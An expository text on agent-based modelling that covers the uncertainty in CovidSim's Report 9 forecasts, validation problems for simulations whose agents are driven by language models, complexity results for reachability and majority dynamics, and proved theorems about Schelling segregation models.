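The team from Amsterdam, London and Poznań that reran the original code reported in February 2021 how strongly CovidSim's predictions depend on its inputs. The program has 940 parameters, counting each entry in a list separately. Many, such as those for vaccination, played no part in simulating Covid at the time. With advice from the Imperial team, the researchers chose 60 for exploratory tests and kept the 19 that appeared to matter. They gave each of these a range based on data or expert opinion and treated all values in the range as equally likely.

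The researchers ran CovidSim 3,000 times for each of two scenarios. Trying just two values for each of 19 parameters would take 524,288 runs, so they had to choose their runs carefully. Their software fitted a formula to the results so far, compared it with new runs, and added more values of the parameters for which the formula had the largest errors.

In both scenarios, the government isolates suspected cases, quarantines their households, imposes social distancing, and closes schools and universities. Distancing and closures begin when the weekly number of new intensive-care cases rises above one threshold and end when it falls below another.

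| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Weekly intensive-care cases that start measures | 60 | 400 |
| Weekly intensive-care cases that end measures | 15 | 300 |
| Relative spread of the inputs | 0.195 | 0.195 |
| Relative spread of predicted deaths | 0.610 | 0.387 |
| Spread of deaths divided by spread of inputs | 3.13 | 1.99 |
| Share of variation due to three parameters | about 50% | about 67% |

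Relative spread is the standard deviation divided by the mean, averaged over the inputs or over the predictions at different times. In the first scenario, the relative spread of CovidSim's predictions was three times that of its inputs. The three most influential parameters were the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious, the effectiveness of social distancing, and the delay before the isolation of cases began. The last two concern how people and governments respond, which is hard to measure in advance.

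Report 9 gave 8,700 deaths for the first scenario. The new runs averaged almost twice that, and some unlikely but possible combinations of inputs gave five to six times as many, roughly 44,000 to 52,000. For the second scenario, a single run with the standard inputs reached 50,000 deaths after about 600 days. With other plausible inputs, deaths reached that total in under 200 days, so a minister who saw only the standard run might have thought there was far more time.

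Even with this uncertainty included, the predictions did not match the data. Recorded deaths in the UK were well above the predictions for the first scenario. The predictions for the second were closer but still did not fit, and in both scenarios the simulated epidemic took off too slowly. Varying 19 parameters was not enough to correct this because the researchers had fixed R0, the starting conditions and the policy thresholds within each scenario, and some of those values were apparently wrong. In a further test, the predictions still did not fit when the researchers chose the thresholds to match the data.

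The preprint *Reproducing the long term predictions from Imperial College CovidSim Report 9* reports that CovidSim would have given a good forecast if the team had assumed a higher initial R0. This makes it less likely that the model's structure was the main problem. But the evidence for the higher R0 includes the deaths that the model was supposed to predict, so the result is a good fit to past data, which is easier to achieve than a good forecast.

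The code's critics and defenders were therefore arguing mostly about something that did not determine how accurate the forecasts were. Eglen's rerun of the reworked version suggests that tidier code with the same R0 would have given nearly the same predictions.

How badly the forecasts failed also depends on their purpose. Report 9 did not claim to match the death count over the following months. Its main message was that the country would need several measures at once and that doing nothing would be disastrous. The wide range of predictions doesn't contradict this. The half-million figure is harder to judge, because it described a country that took no measures, and the UK took many.

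### Agents without written rules

A patient reader can at least find CovidSim's assumptions in its code and input files. Since 2023 many researchers have built simulations in which a large language model chooses what each agent does. Each agent typically has a persona (a short description of who it is), a memory of past events, and sometimes plans. The program puts these and the current situation into a prompt, and the model's reply becomes the agent's next action.

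Such an agent still has a local function in the mathematical sense. If the weights, prompt and random seed are fixed, the same situation should lead to the same action. But the function depends on billions of numbers, and nobody can tell from them how the agent would behave in a new situation. *Large Language Models for Agent-Based Modelling* (2025) contrasts this with conventional agents, whose rules a modeller can inspect and change one at a time. Rewording the prompt may change the function, and if a company releases a new version of its model to replace the old one, every agent's behaviour may change at once. The language-model agent on Schelling's board was an unusually easy case, because it only had to count its neighbours and there was a correct answer.

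Larooij and Törnberg see several further obstacles to validation. Language models tend to be more polite and wordy than people, and they often exaggerate stereotypes when asked to play members of a social group. They can also respond erratically to situations unlike anything in their training data, and social scientists often want to simulate such situations. The training data also includes scientific literature, so a simulated society may display a well-known effect because the model is repeating a published finding, rather than because the agents' interactions produced it.

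For their review, Larooij and Törnberg searched a database in March 2025 and found 209 papers. They added others from reference lists and kept 35 that used language models to simulate interacting people. Ten of the 35 modelled conversation or the writing of content, ten modelled group dynamics such as herding, and eight modelled the spread of something through a network, with some papers counted under more than one topic. The researchers had validated their simulations in five main ways:

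- They asked experts, crowd workers or another language model whether the behaviour seemed believable.
- They looked for familiar social patterns in the results.
- They compared the results with those of earlier models.
- They compared the output with data from real people, such as social media posts or experimental results.
- They checked the simulation's internal consistency, for example by varying its parameters.

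Believable behaviour can be a poor test of whether a simulation serves its purpose. In one of the 35 papers reviewed by Larooij and Törnberg, people tried to tell simulated Reddit conversations from real ones. If they couldn't, that would show that the posts were convincing, but the simulation could still be wrong about how a change in moderation would affect the site. Larooij and Törnberg conclude that studies often relied on such judgements of plausibility, or on results only loosely connected to the mechanism in question, and that language models may have made validation harder. At a minimum, they ask that a test fit the model's purpose, use evidence from real people, and cover several runs. They acknowledge as a limitation that one person classified all the papers.

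### A prompt in three formats

In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) accept that simulations need to resemble the world but argue that a finding should also survive changes the researcher considers unimportant. Testing for this amounts to a systematic search for artefacts.

Ye and colleagues' clearest evidence comes from a ten-round repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two cooperators get 3 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and a defector facing a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets nothing. Every agent had a persona describing it as strategic and keen to maximise its payoff. They wrote this persona as a paragraph of prose, as a bulleted list and as a table, keeping the meaning the same, and ran each condition 30 times. Switching between two of these formats changed the cooperation rate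 by 76 percentage points with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, but by only 1 percentage point with another of the four models they tested.

A difference of 76 points is far too large to be sampling error. Two researchers who wrote personas in different formats could have reported opposite conclusions about whether strategic agents cooperate. The 1-point result shows that the problem isn't universal. A test on one model is therefore little evidence about another, so researchers would have to repeat the audit whenever they changed models.

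The second experiment simulated political echo chambers on a social network. Measured polarisation changed consistently with how strongly like-minded agents tended to be connected and with which agents held the best-connected positions. This is weaker evidence of a fault than a change in results when a persona is rewritten from prose to a table, which corresponds to nothing in the world. The model is partly about who is connected to whom, and one would expect real polarisation to depend on that.

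Ye and colleagues argue that the amount of checking should depend on the claim. If a simulation is used to suggest hypotheses, its users should at least show that the result doesn't depend on a single prompt, seed or model. Claims about causes also require tests of the agents' memory, interactions and environment, and policy advice requires the most checking. These checks can expose fragile results, but a result could pass all of them and still not be true of people, for example if every language model shares the same bias.

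### Testing the agents against people

Researchers can look for such a bias by giving the agents an experiment that people have already done. Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025), in *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, propose a two-stage version of this test. They first add components to a simple agent until it reproduces published human results, then use the same agent to predict the results of new experiments. They count an agent as validated if it shows a statistically significant effect in the same direction as people.

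Their first test used a 2016 experiment by Jordan and colleagues on why people punish selfishness that did not harm them:

1. One player has $10 and gives nothing to another. A third player, who is watching, may pay $2 to take $6 away from the selfish one.
2. A fourth player, who knows whether the third player punished, decides how much money to send to that player. The experimenter triples the amount.
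3. The third player decides how much of the tripled sum to return.

People sent more money to punishers, and punishers did return more. Cross and colleagues' simplest agents, which used the model GPT-4o, punished every time, so there were no non-punishers to compare them with. Giving the agents different personas produced some non-punishers, but the agents still sent similar amounts to both groups. They sent punishers significantly more, by 22 per cent, only after the researchers also prompted them to consider what kind of person their partner was.

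The second test used a 2014 experiment by Feinberg and colleagues. In groups of four, each person received 10 points and chose how many to put into a common fund, which the experimenter doubled and shared equally. Each contributed point therefore returned only half a point to the contributor, although the group gained. People contributed more when they could send gossip about one another to future partners, and more still when they could also vote to exclude someone from a round. The agents from the first test reproduced the effect of gossip, but they needed another component, a question about the best long-term strategy, to reproduce the additional effect of exclusion.

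The partial success in the second test is better evidence than the success in the first, because Cross and colleagues had settled on those agents before trying them on gossip. Adding components until the results match is a form of fitting, and the need for a new component suggests that the agents would not carry over reliably to a third experiment. The standard for a match is also loose, since an effect in the right direction would count even if it were five times too large.

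Both experiments were published years before GPT-4o, so its training data may have included the results. The simplest agents still failed, so such data was not enough by itself to produce the right behaviour, but the added prompts could have helped the model to use it. The second stage produced new predictions. Agents punished less often when nobody would find out, though many still did, and groups contributed more when they could talk before each round. If experiments with people confirmed these predictions, and the results were not already in the training data, that would be much stronger support than either replication.

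Other researchers try to start from better data. *ABSClaw* (He, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that draws personas from surveys and censuses, places from maps, and connections from real social networks. In three case studies, one for each kind of data, this brought the results closer to observed outcomes. But realistic personas do not guarantee realistic decisions. The paper cites a benchmark covering more than 480,000 survey records on which language models were only about 30 to 40 per cent accurate.

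Modellers can also leave less to the language model. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates the companies that build AI systems, the organisations that test them, and their customers, funders and regulators. Language models make only strategic decisions, such as how a company invests, and written rules govern the market. A second version replaces the language models with written rules as well, so the researchers can run it many times and check whether both versions show effects in the same direction. In their simulations, keeping a test's contents secret usually narrowed the gap between a system's score and its users' satisfaction, but on a few tests it widened it. Dave and colleagues present this as a hypothesis for others to test on real data.

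## Why exact analysis is hard in general

Researchers estimate a model's behaviour from runs because they cannot easily work it out exactly. Better mathematics may reduce the shortage of rigorous tools, the second drawback that Laubenbacher and colleagues listed, but it probably cannot remove it, because some questions about these models are among the hardest that a computer with a reasonable amount of memory can answer.

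The phase space of a deterministic model contains the answer to every question about its runs, but it grows exponentially with the number of agents. Ten agents with two states each have 1,024 configurations. A hundred have 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, and a computer that examined a billion configurations per second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all. Even so, a question about a phase space this large can be easy if some method answers it without examining the configurations one by one. Similarly, there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ whole numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰, but the last digit of any of them is enough to tell whether it is even.

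### The reachability problem

The planner's question about gridlock is an example of what Laubenbacher and colleagues call the configuration reachability problem, which is to determine whether a model that starts from one configuration, C, ever reaches another, C′. In an epidemic model, C might have a handful of infected people and C′ a large share of the population infected. In the phase space, the problem is to find whether a path of arrows leads from C to C′.

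For a deterministic model with finitely many configurations, we can always determine whether C leads to C′ by running the model from C until it reaches C′ or has taken as many steps as there are configurations. After that many steps the model must be repeating itself, so if it has not reached C′, it never will. *Complexity of the dynamics of reaction systems* (2019) uses this argument for a model of chemical reactions. The method needs very little memory, but it can take a very long time. For 100 two-state agents, the program stores the current configuration, the target and a step counter, about 300 bits in all, but may need 10³⁰ steps.

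Complexity theory classifies problems by how fast the time and memory needed to solve them grow with the length of the input, which here is the description of the agents, their rules, the schedule and the two configurations. The class P contains the problems that a program can solve in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in that length, such as n² or n³. PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Everything in P is also in PSPACE, because a program that takes n² steps can use at most about n² cells of memory. Most researchers believe that PSPACE is larger than P, but nobody has proved it.

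The method above shows that reachability is in PSPACE. Reachability is also PSPACE-complete, which means that a program can translate any problem in PSPACE into a reachability problem in polynomial time. A polynomial-time method for reachability would therefore solve every problem in PSPACE in polynomial time. Computer scientists prove that reachability is PSPACE-complete by showing that agents can imitate a computer.

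### How agents imitate a Turing machine

A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer. It has a tape divided into cells, each holding one symbol, and a head that sits on one cell and is in one of a few internal states. At each step, the head follows a fixed table that uses its state and the symbol under it to determine which symbol to write, which state to enter, and whether to move one cell left or right or to stop. In the bounded version, the head uses only a stretch of tape proportional to the length of the input.

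Barrett, Hunt and colleagues (2001), in *Analysis Problems for Sequential Dynamical Systems and Communicating State Machines*, start from such a machine and a line of agents, one for each cell. An agent's state records the symbol in its cell and, if the head is there, the head's internal state. If all agents update at once, the local function can be as follows:

1. An agent whose cell has the head writes the new symbol. If the head is about to leave, the agent deletes its record of it.
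2. An agent next to the head checks whether the head is about to move to its cell. If so, it records the head with its new internal state.
3. All other agents stay as they are.

For example, a machine can add 1 to a binary number by starting at the last digit in the state "carry". If it reads a 1, it writes 0 and moves left, still carrying. If it reads a 0, it writes 1 and stops in the state "done". Three agents can use this machine to turn 011, which is 3, into 100, which is 4:

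| Step | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1, carry |
| 1 | 0 | 1, carry | 0 |
| 2 | 0, carry | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1, done | 0 | 0 |

Each agent uses only its own state and its neighbours' states, and each step of the model reproduces one step of the machine. A similar construction works when the agents take turns.

Reachability is therefore PSPACE-complete. Every problem in PSPACE has a Turing machine that solves it on a tape of polynomial length. The machine can be designed to wipe its tape and return to the first cell before it answers yes, so that it answers yes in only one configuration. Starting from the configuration that represents the input, the line of agents reaches this one exactly when the answer to the original problem is yes. *Reachability in Cooperating Systems with Architectural Constraints is PSPACE-Complete* (2013) uses the same kind of machine to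 prove the result for software components connected in a line.

### Very simple agents are enough

The agents in the example have six possible states and can tell left from right. Barrett and colleagues showed that exact analysis can be hard without either feature. In their final version, every agent has two states, the same number of neighbours and the same rule, and the rule depends only on how many of the agent and its neighbours are in state 1.

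Their proof encodes several numbers in one count. Suppose the original agents have states 0, 1 and 2. The proof replaces each agent with two equal-sized blocks of two-state agents, and the block size for successive original agents is 1, 3, 9, 1, 3, 9 and so on. An original agent's state is the number of its blocks that are switched on. If an agent with blocks of size 3 is in state 1, and its neighbours, with blocks of size 1 and 9, are both in state 2, the total count is 3 + 2 + 18 = 23. In base 3, 23 is 212, and these digits are the three original states. No other combination of states gives the same count, so a rule that uses only the count can still depend on all three states.

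Even majority voting can be hard to predict. In *Convergence of Opinion Diffusion is PSPACE-complete*, Chistikov, Lisowski and colleagues (2019) study a model in which each person holds opinion 0 or 1 and switches if most of their influencers disagree. Everyone updates at once, and influence can be one-way. Deciding whether the opinions will ever settle is PSPACE-complete, even if nobody has more than six influencers.

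This is surprising because majority voting cannot directly represent the logical operation "not". Giving an agent more influencers with opinion 1 can never make it switch to 0. The proof therefore represents each true-or-false value with two agents that hold opposite opinions, (1,0) for true and (0,1) for false, so that swapping the two performs "not".

If all influence is mutual, the difficulty depends on the schedule. Goles, Montealegre and colleagues (2015), in *PSPACE-Completeness of Majority Automata Networks*, ask whether a particular agent that starts at 0 will ever switch to 1:

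| Schedule | Long-run behaviour | Difficulty of the question |
|---|---|---|
| All agents at once | A fixed point or a two-step cycle | In P |
| One agent after another | A fixed point | In P |
| Groups of agents, one group after another | Cycles of any length are possible | PSPACE-complete |

The third result holds even if each group is limited to a fixed size, so this schedule is far harder to analyse than the other two, although it looks like a compromise between them.

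### Models that are easier to analyse

The first two rows of the table belong to a larger class of models with threshold rules. Under such a rule, an agent takes state 1 if at least k of its inputs are 1, where k may differ between agents. The five-voter election is an example. Each voter's own preference counts as one of its inputs, and k is 3 for the centre voter and 1 for the outer voters.

Barrett and colleagues proved that if influence is mutual and agents take turns, such a model always reaches a fixed point. Their proof gives each configuration a score. Each connection between two agents in different states adds 1. An agent with d neighbours adds k if its state is 1 and d + 2 − k if its state is 0. Whenever an agent changes state, the score falls by at least 2. With n agents and m connections, the score starts at no more than 3m + n and cannot fall below n, so there can be at most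 3m/2 changes in total.

In the election, the starting score is 15. If b votes first and switches to candidate 1, the score falls to 13. A unanimous vote for candidate 1 has a score of 7. A network with 1,000 agents and 5,000 connections can change at most 7,500 times, although the model has about 10³⁰¹ configurations, so running the program until nothing changes gives an exact answer efficiently.

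Some network shapes also make exact analysis easier. Chistikov and colleagues show that if influence never runs in a loop, opinions settle within as many steps as there are links in the longest chain of influence. If everyone influences everyone else and the number of people is odd, they all agree after one step. An even number of people can split equally, in which case each person sees a majority for the other side, so they all switch at every step, forever.

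When a model's rules are linear, later configurations can be computed without simulating every step. Multiplying a configuration by the model's matrix A gives the next configuration, so multiplying it by A² gives the one after that. Squaring A² gives A⁴, squaring again gives A⁸, and 100 squarings of A give the matrix for 2¹⁰⁰ steps. With 100 two-state agents, this takes about 100 million elementary operations, which a laptop can do in seconds. Finding the lengths of all the cycles can take much longer because, as Laubenbacher and colleagues point out, it may require factorising very large numbers.

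### Infinite grids

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. If one could, someone could use it to write a program D that reads another program's code and checks whether that program would stop when given its own code. D would then run forever if the answer was yes and stop if it was no. Given its own code, D would stop if and only if it did not stop, which is impossible.

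A problem is undecidable if no program gives the right answer in every case. Turing's proof that the halting problem is undecidable does not apply to a machine with a bounded tape, because one can run such a machine until it halts or repeats a configuration. An infinite grid may have room for an unlimited tape. The Game of Life can simulate any Turing machine on such a grid, so no program can determine, for every pair of finite patterns, whether the first will eventually produce the second.

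The difficulty of reachability therefore depends on the limits placed on the system. *PSPACE-Completeness of the Reachability Relation of Robust Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes reachability as PSPACE-complete for systems with limited space and P-complete for those with limited time. P-complete problems are the hardest in P, and computer scientists doubt that parallel processing can speed them up greatly.

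Langton's ant illustrates all of these possibilities. In *Complexity of Langton's Ant*, Gajardo and colleagues arrange coloured cells into logic gates. The colours of a gate's input cells determine the ant's path through it, and the ant changes the colour of an output cell only on some paths. Combined gates can compute any logical circuit, so deciding whether the ant will ever visit a particular cell is at least as hard as any problem in P.

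They also prove that some questions about the ant are undecidable, but only for starting patterns that contain infinitely many copies of a circuit. Whether these questions are decidable for finite starting patterns is still open, though a proof of the highway conjecture would settle it.

The ant always leaves a finite region eventually, and Etse proved in 2026 that the region's colouring never repeats before it does. If a colouring occurred twice, the ant must have left each cell it visited between the two occurrences an even number of times. At a corner of the visited area, this is possible only if that part of the ant's path begins or ends there. Since the area would have at least three corners and the path has only two ends, no colouring can repeat. A region of d cells has 2ᵈ colourings, so the ant stays for at most 2ᵈ steps.

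For rectangles with a fixed number of rows, Etse found much lower limits, such as 10n − 4 steps for three rows and n columns. These limits are polynomial in n, so running the ant is an efficient way to find out whether it visits a given cell before leaving the rectangle. For squares, the best proven limit, (n + 1)!, grows faster than any polynomial, and nobody knows whether the question is in P or PSPACE-hard (at least as hard as everything in PSPACE). Tsukiji and Hagiwara proved that a similar question is PSPACE-complete if there is a third colour on which the ant goes straight. Their construction does not work with two colours, because the ant can then cross each border between cells in only one direction.

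### A proof for every number of agents

Modellers often want a result that holds for every population size. Whether such a result holds can be undecidable even if every model is finite. For example, a line of n agents can imitate the first n tape cells of a Turing machine that starts on a blank tape. If the head runs off the end, the model stops without an answer. For any given n, running the model for long enough shows whether it ever reaches the state "done". But the statement "no model in the family ever reaches done" is true exactly when the original machine never finishes, and no program can decide that for all machines. Krzysztof Apt and Dexter Kozen published a result of this kind in 1986.

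A proof that covers every size therefore needs an idea specific to the model. One example is the score for threshold rules, which works for any network. Another is Etse's proof for rectangles with two rows. It shows that the ant crosses each inner column at most three times, taking two steps each time, regardless of the number of columns. The two end columns add six steps in total, so with n columns the ant takes at most 6(n − 2) + 6 = 6(n − 1) steps.

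### Checking every configuration

A model checker starts with the initial configurations of a finite model and repeatedly adds all their possible successors until it finds no new ones. If a configuration violates the property, the checker can show a run that leads to it. If none does, the property is a theorem about that model. When the rules involve chance, the checker follows every possible outcome, including those that a thousand simulation runs would probably miss.

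The main obstacle is the growth of the phase space, which computer scientists call state explosion. Kim, Jamroga and colleagues (2025) write in *Practical Abstractions for Model Checking Continuous-Time Multi-Agent Systems* that models of real systems are often too large even to generate, let alone check.

Kim and colleagues reduce the size by abstraction, removing some variables from the description of the agents before the tool generates any configurations. The smaller model has to allow for every value a removed variable could have had, so it includes all the runs of the original and perhaps some that the original could not produce. If no run of the smaller model breaks a rule, no run of the original does either, but the original may still follow a rule that the smaller model breaks. This requires less than the exact simplification described earlier, in which the small model has to predict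 the large one at every step.

In *Combining model checking with simulation-based techniques for protocol verification*, Ishibashi and Ogata (2026) apply a related method to protocols for sending messages over unreliable channels. In one protocol, messages wait in queues, and longer queues soon make direct checking infeasible. They replaced each queue with a single slot, checked the smaller model completely, and proved that it can match every step of the larger one. They had to work out the right correspondence between the two models themselves. Their check of the smaller model covered message numbers only up to 64, so a claim about unlimited numbers would need a further argument.

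Symmetry can reduce the phase space even more. If agents are interchangeable, only the number in each state matters. *Upper Expected Meeting Times for Interdependent Stochastic Agents* (2025) gives the general formula: m agents with N states each have Nᵐ configurations but only C(N + m − 1, m) different sets of counts, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For 100 two-state agents, this reduces about 10³⁰ configurations to 101. For an SIR epidemic with 100 people who all mix equally, it reduces about 5 × 10⁴⁷ configurations to 5,151.

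The reduction is much smaller if the agents differ. Ten groups of ten two-state agents, interchangeable only within each group, have 11¹⁰ cases, or about 26 billion. If every agent has a different position in a network, there may be no reduction at all.

Symmetry also helped Etse check all 2.4 × 10²⁴ colourings of the 9 × 9 square. The ant can enter the square in 36 places, but rotations and reflections reduce these to five, and Etse's program covers all five in one search.

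### What the hardness results leave open

PSPACE-completeness applies to general methods, which must work for every model in a class, including the hardest. The proofs build networks that act as computers, which shows that the class contains hard models. They don't show that most models in the class are hard, or that a particular road network or market acts as a computer. They also don't apply to a single question about one model of fixed size, which may have a short proof that nobody has found yet.

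Exact results can be proved even for a model that can imitate any computer, such as the Game of Life. In *The Ultimate Fate of Life Is Not Shared*, Gan, Li and Zhu (2026) study the configurations that can appear after any number of steps, however large, if the right start is chosen for each number. They prove that a certain finite pattern and its quarter-turn rotation can each occur in such configurations, but never both in the same one, however far apart they are.

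The proof works backwards in time. If the pattern is present now, it must also have been present earlier, along with a vertical strip of cells that gets longer the further back one goes. The rotated pattern likewise requires a horizontal strip. Far enough back, the two strips would cross and require the same cell to be both 0 and 1. A computer checked two finite facts about small areas of the board, and ordinary mathematics extended them to the infinite board and unlimited time.

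### Is there always a shortcut?

Stephen Wolfram argues that many simple systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that no method can predict their behavior much faster than running them. In 1986 he asked how common irreducibility is among cellular automata. Barrett and colleagues answered "quite common", and concluded from their PSPACE-completeness results that no prediction method is likely to be more efficient than simulation.

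Assuming that PSPACE is larger than P, the PSPACE-completeness results rule out a polynomial-time method for the whole class, but they do not rule out smaller speedups that still leave the running time above polynomial. For example, a method that took 2^√n steps for n agents would need about a thousand steps for 100 agents, instead of 10³⁰. No such method is known, but PSPACE-completeness alone does not exclude it.

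A theorem that Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965 gives Wolfram firmer support. They proved that some problems that a Turing machine can solve in a given time cannot be solved in much less. So if a cellular automaton can imitate every Turing machine without much delay, no single method can, for every starting pattern, predict the automaton's behavior dramatically faster than running it. This conclusion does not depend on any unproved assumption, but it rules out only a method that works for every starting pattern, and many individual patterns may still be easy to predict.

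Whether a shortcut is known depends on the rule. Rule 90, in which a cell becomes 1 when its two neighbours differ, has one. If it starts from a single 1, the cell at distance d after t steps is 1 exactly when t + d is even and every 1 in the binary form of (t + d)/2 is matched by a 1 in the same place of t. This makes it possible to find the state of a cell after a trillion steps by comparing two 40-digit binary numbers. Nobody knows a comparable method for Rule 30. Wolfram's third prize question, which is still open, is whether finding the nth cell of Rule 30's centre column always takes at least roughly n steps of work.

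Even if Rule 30 is irreducible in this sense, Condrey's theorem still holds that none of its columns ever becomes constant from a finite, nonzero start. Threshold models are similar. Goles and colleagues report that predicting a single agent under majority rule is P-complete when all agents update at once, so using many processors probably can't speed it up greatly. Yet a short calculation with scores proves that every such model comes to rest if the agents take turns.

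## Models for which theorems were proved, and how they compare with the simulations

Mathematicians have proved theorems about several models that other researchers had simulated for years. In most cases the individual runs were sound, but people wrongly generalised from small systems or from samples that missed rare cases.

### Schelling's model with noise

The first theorems about Schelling's model concerned a modified version. The original can settle into a huge number of configurations, and its starting configuration affects which one it reaches. The economist Peyton Young addressed this by adding noise. His agents fill a ring with no vacancies, and each is content if at least one of its two neighbours is of its own type. Pairs of agents swap places if this makes both content, but with a small probability they also make swaps that leave one or both worse off. Like mutation in the metanorms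 model, these harmful swaps make the long-run probability of each configuration independent of the starting one.

Young proved that as the noise approaches zero, nearly all the long-run probability falls on complete segregation, with each type in a single block. Junfu Zhang extended the result to two dimensions, where the most likely configurations are those with the shortest border between the types.

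Simulations of Schelling's own rules usually end in a patchwork instead. *Exponential Segregation in a Two-Dimensional Schelling Model with Tolerant Individuals* (Immorlica, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2015) cites an observation by Mobius and Rosenblat that helps to explain the difference. The noisy model soon reaches a moderately segregated configuration and can stay near one for an exponentially long time before the solid blocks form. A simulation of the noisy model, run for any practical length of time, would therefore show a patchwork too. In any case, Young's and Zhang's theorems do not cover agents who never make a move that leaves them worse off.

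### Segregation on a ring

Brandt, Immorlica and colleagues (2012), in *An Analysis of One-Dimensional Schelling Segregation*, were the first to rigorously analyse a version of Schelling's model without noise. They place n agents on a ring and choose each one's type by a fair coin toss. An agent is content if at least half of its 2w nearest neighbours, w on each side, are of its own type. At each step, two agents chosen at random swap places if they are of opposite types, both are discontent, and each would be content in the other's place. Brandt and colleagues proved that if n is large enough compared with w, the average length of a single-type stretch at the end does not depend on n and is at most polynomial in w.

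Their proof relies on firewalls, which are rows of w + 1 agents of the same type. Suppose w is 4 and five stars sit side by side. Each has the other four among its eight neighbours, so at least half of its neighbours are stars, whatever happens elsewhere. All five are content and will never move.

Firewalls explain why the size of the ring does not matter. With w = 4, counting along a random starting ring, it takes about 62 places on average to reach five stars in a row, and the same to reach five zeros in a row. Five zeros in a row form a firewall that a stretch of stars cannot extend through, so the stretch stays short.

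For larger neighbourhoods, the firewalls present at the start are too rare to give a useful bound. With w = 60, the same walk would take more than 10¹⁸ places. Brandt and colleagues therefore had to show that new firewalls form during the run. By chance, many regions start with a modest surplus of one type. The minority agents there are discontent and tend to leave. The chance that they all leave before an opposing surplus spreads in from outside is small, but it shrinks only polynomially as w grows. Firewalls of both types therefore form within a distance polynomial in w of almost every agent. The original bound on the average stretch was of order w². Immorlica and colleagues report that a later proof reduced it to order w, the best possible.

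Schelling's early trials used a line of 60 agents, each with four neighbours on either side. Agents who wanted at least half of their neighbours to be like them ended up with about 80 per cent like them. A stretch of ten like agents fills a sixth of this line and looks like a segregated society, but it would be a tiny part of a ring of a million agents.

Brandt and colleagues describe the outcome as nearly integrated, which is fair for the city as a whole. But Schelling measured how many of an agent's neighbours were of its own type, and a segregated stretch about as long as a neighbourhood is enough to give many agents a majority of such neighbours. His figure of 80 per cent is therefore compatible with the theorem, but it does not imply that the segregated areas grow with the city.

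### More tolerance, more segregation

In *Digital Morphogenesis via Schelling Segregation*, Barmpalias, Elwes and Lewis-Pye (2013) worked out what happens on the ring at almost every other threshold. In their model, two discontent agents can swap if neither ends up with fewer like neighbours than before. The table gives their results for large w and much larger n, and the share of agents who would be discontent at the start if w were 60.

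| Share of like agents required | Example | Discontent at the start | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.353 | 0.30 | 0.0003% | Almost nobody ever moves |
| Between 0.353 and 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.2% | Most agents end up in stretches of a length exponential in w |
| Exactly 0.5 | 0.50 | 46% | Stretches of a length polynomial in w |
| Above 0.5 | 0.70 | Nearly all | Complete segregation |

Agents who require 38 per cent of their neighbourhood to be of their own type end up far more segregated than agents who require 50 per cent, even though they are more tolerant. At 50 per cent, almost half the agents are discontent from the start, so single-type areas begin to form everywhere and soon block one another. At 38 per cent, only agents in unusually one-sided neighbourhoods are discontent, so few such areas start to form. When a discontent star leaves a neighbourhood full of zeros, a zero takes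 its place, which may make nearby stars discontent as well. The area of zeros then spreads a long way before it meets an area of stars. Between 35.3 and 50 per cent, lowering the requirement makes the starting points rarer and the final single-type stretches longer.

The reversal at 0.353 comes from a second rare feature of the starting ring. Some stretches of w + 1 agents contain enough stars to keep one another content whatever happens outside, and these can stop an area of zeros from spreading. Below 0.353 such stretches are much more common than discontent agents, so nothing spreads far. Above 0.353 they are much rarer. The exact boundary κ solves

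(1/2 − κ)^(1−2κ) = (1 − κ)^(2−2κ)

and the theorems do not cover a threshold of exactly κ.

On the ring, greater tolerance increases segregation in a range between the two thresholds that Schelling tried on his checkerboard, a half and about a third, so trying only those two would suggest that tolerance always reduces segregation. But the theorems have little bearing on his trials with four neighbours on each side, because "exponential in w" allows an unspecified constant in the exponent, and if that constant is small enough, the bound is trivial when w is 4.

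### From the ring to the board

Immorlica and colleagues proved a similar result for a square board whose opposite edges join. An agent's neighbourhood is the square of side 2w + 1 around it. Agents require slightly less than half of their neighbourhood to be like them, a share of (1 − ε)/2 for some small ε. A discontent agent changes type instead of moving, as if it had left the city and a newcomer of the other type had taken its place. At the end, the expected distance from an agent to the nearest agent of the other type is e^(Θ(w²)), meaning it lies between e^(aw²) and e^(bw²) for positive constants a and b that depend on ε. The exponent is proportional to ε²w², so here too, a little more tolerance produces larger segregated areas.

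The proof is harder for the board than for the ring because most of the discontent agents on the board cause only a few changes nearby. An area spreads widely only if it begins with an even more one-sided neighbourhood, which Immorlica and colleagues call viral. They compare the area's growth with first-passage percolation, a standard model in which something spreads across a grid with random delays, to show that such an area can often engulf a given agent before any influence from the other type arrives.

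This theorem agrees with simulations that produce large patches of both types, such as one with w = 20 and a threshold of 0.40 on a board 750 squares wide. It assumes that w is large compared with 1/ε and that the board is large compared with w. It does not cover swaps, vacant squares, or Schelling's neighbourhoods of eight squares.

Barmpalias, Elwes and Lewis-Pye (2015), in *Unperturbed Schelling Segregation in Two or Three Dimensions*, also let discontent agents change type, but they allow the two types to have different thresholds. They prove that either almost nobody changes or one type takes over almost everywhere, except in small gaps between the two cases that the proofs do not settle. They defend the assumption of large neighbourhoods as a mathematical device and report that fairly small values of w usually give a clear outcome in simulations. This is reasonable, but claims about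 small neighbourhoods are still supported only by simulations.

Most programmers follow Schelling in leaving some squares vacant, and much less has been proved about that version. *Relocation without preference* (2026) proves that, in a model with empty houses, neighbourhoods containing both types disappear at least exponentially fast if no family moves purely at random. However, each neighbourhood holds only two families, and the model ignores where the neighbourhoods are, so it cannot show whether one part of a city becomes segregated from another.

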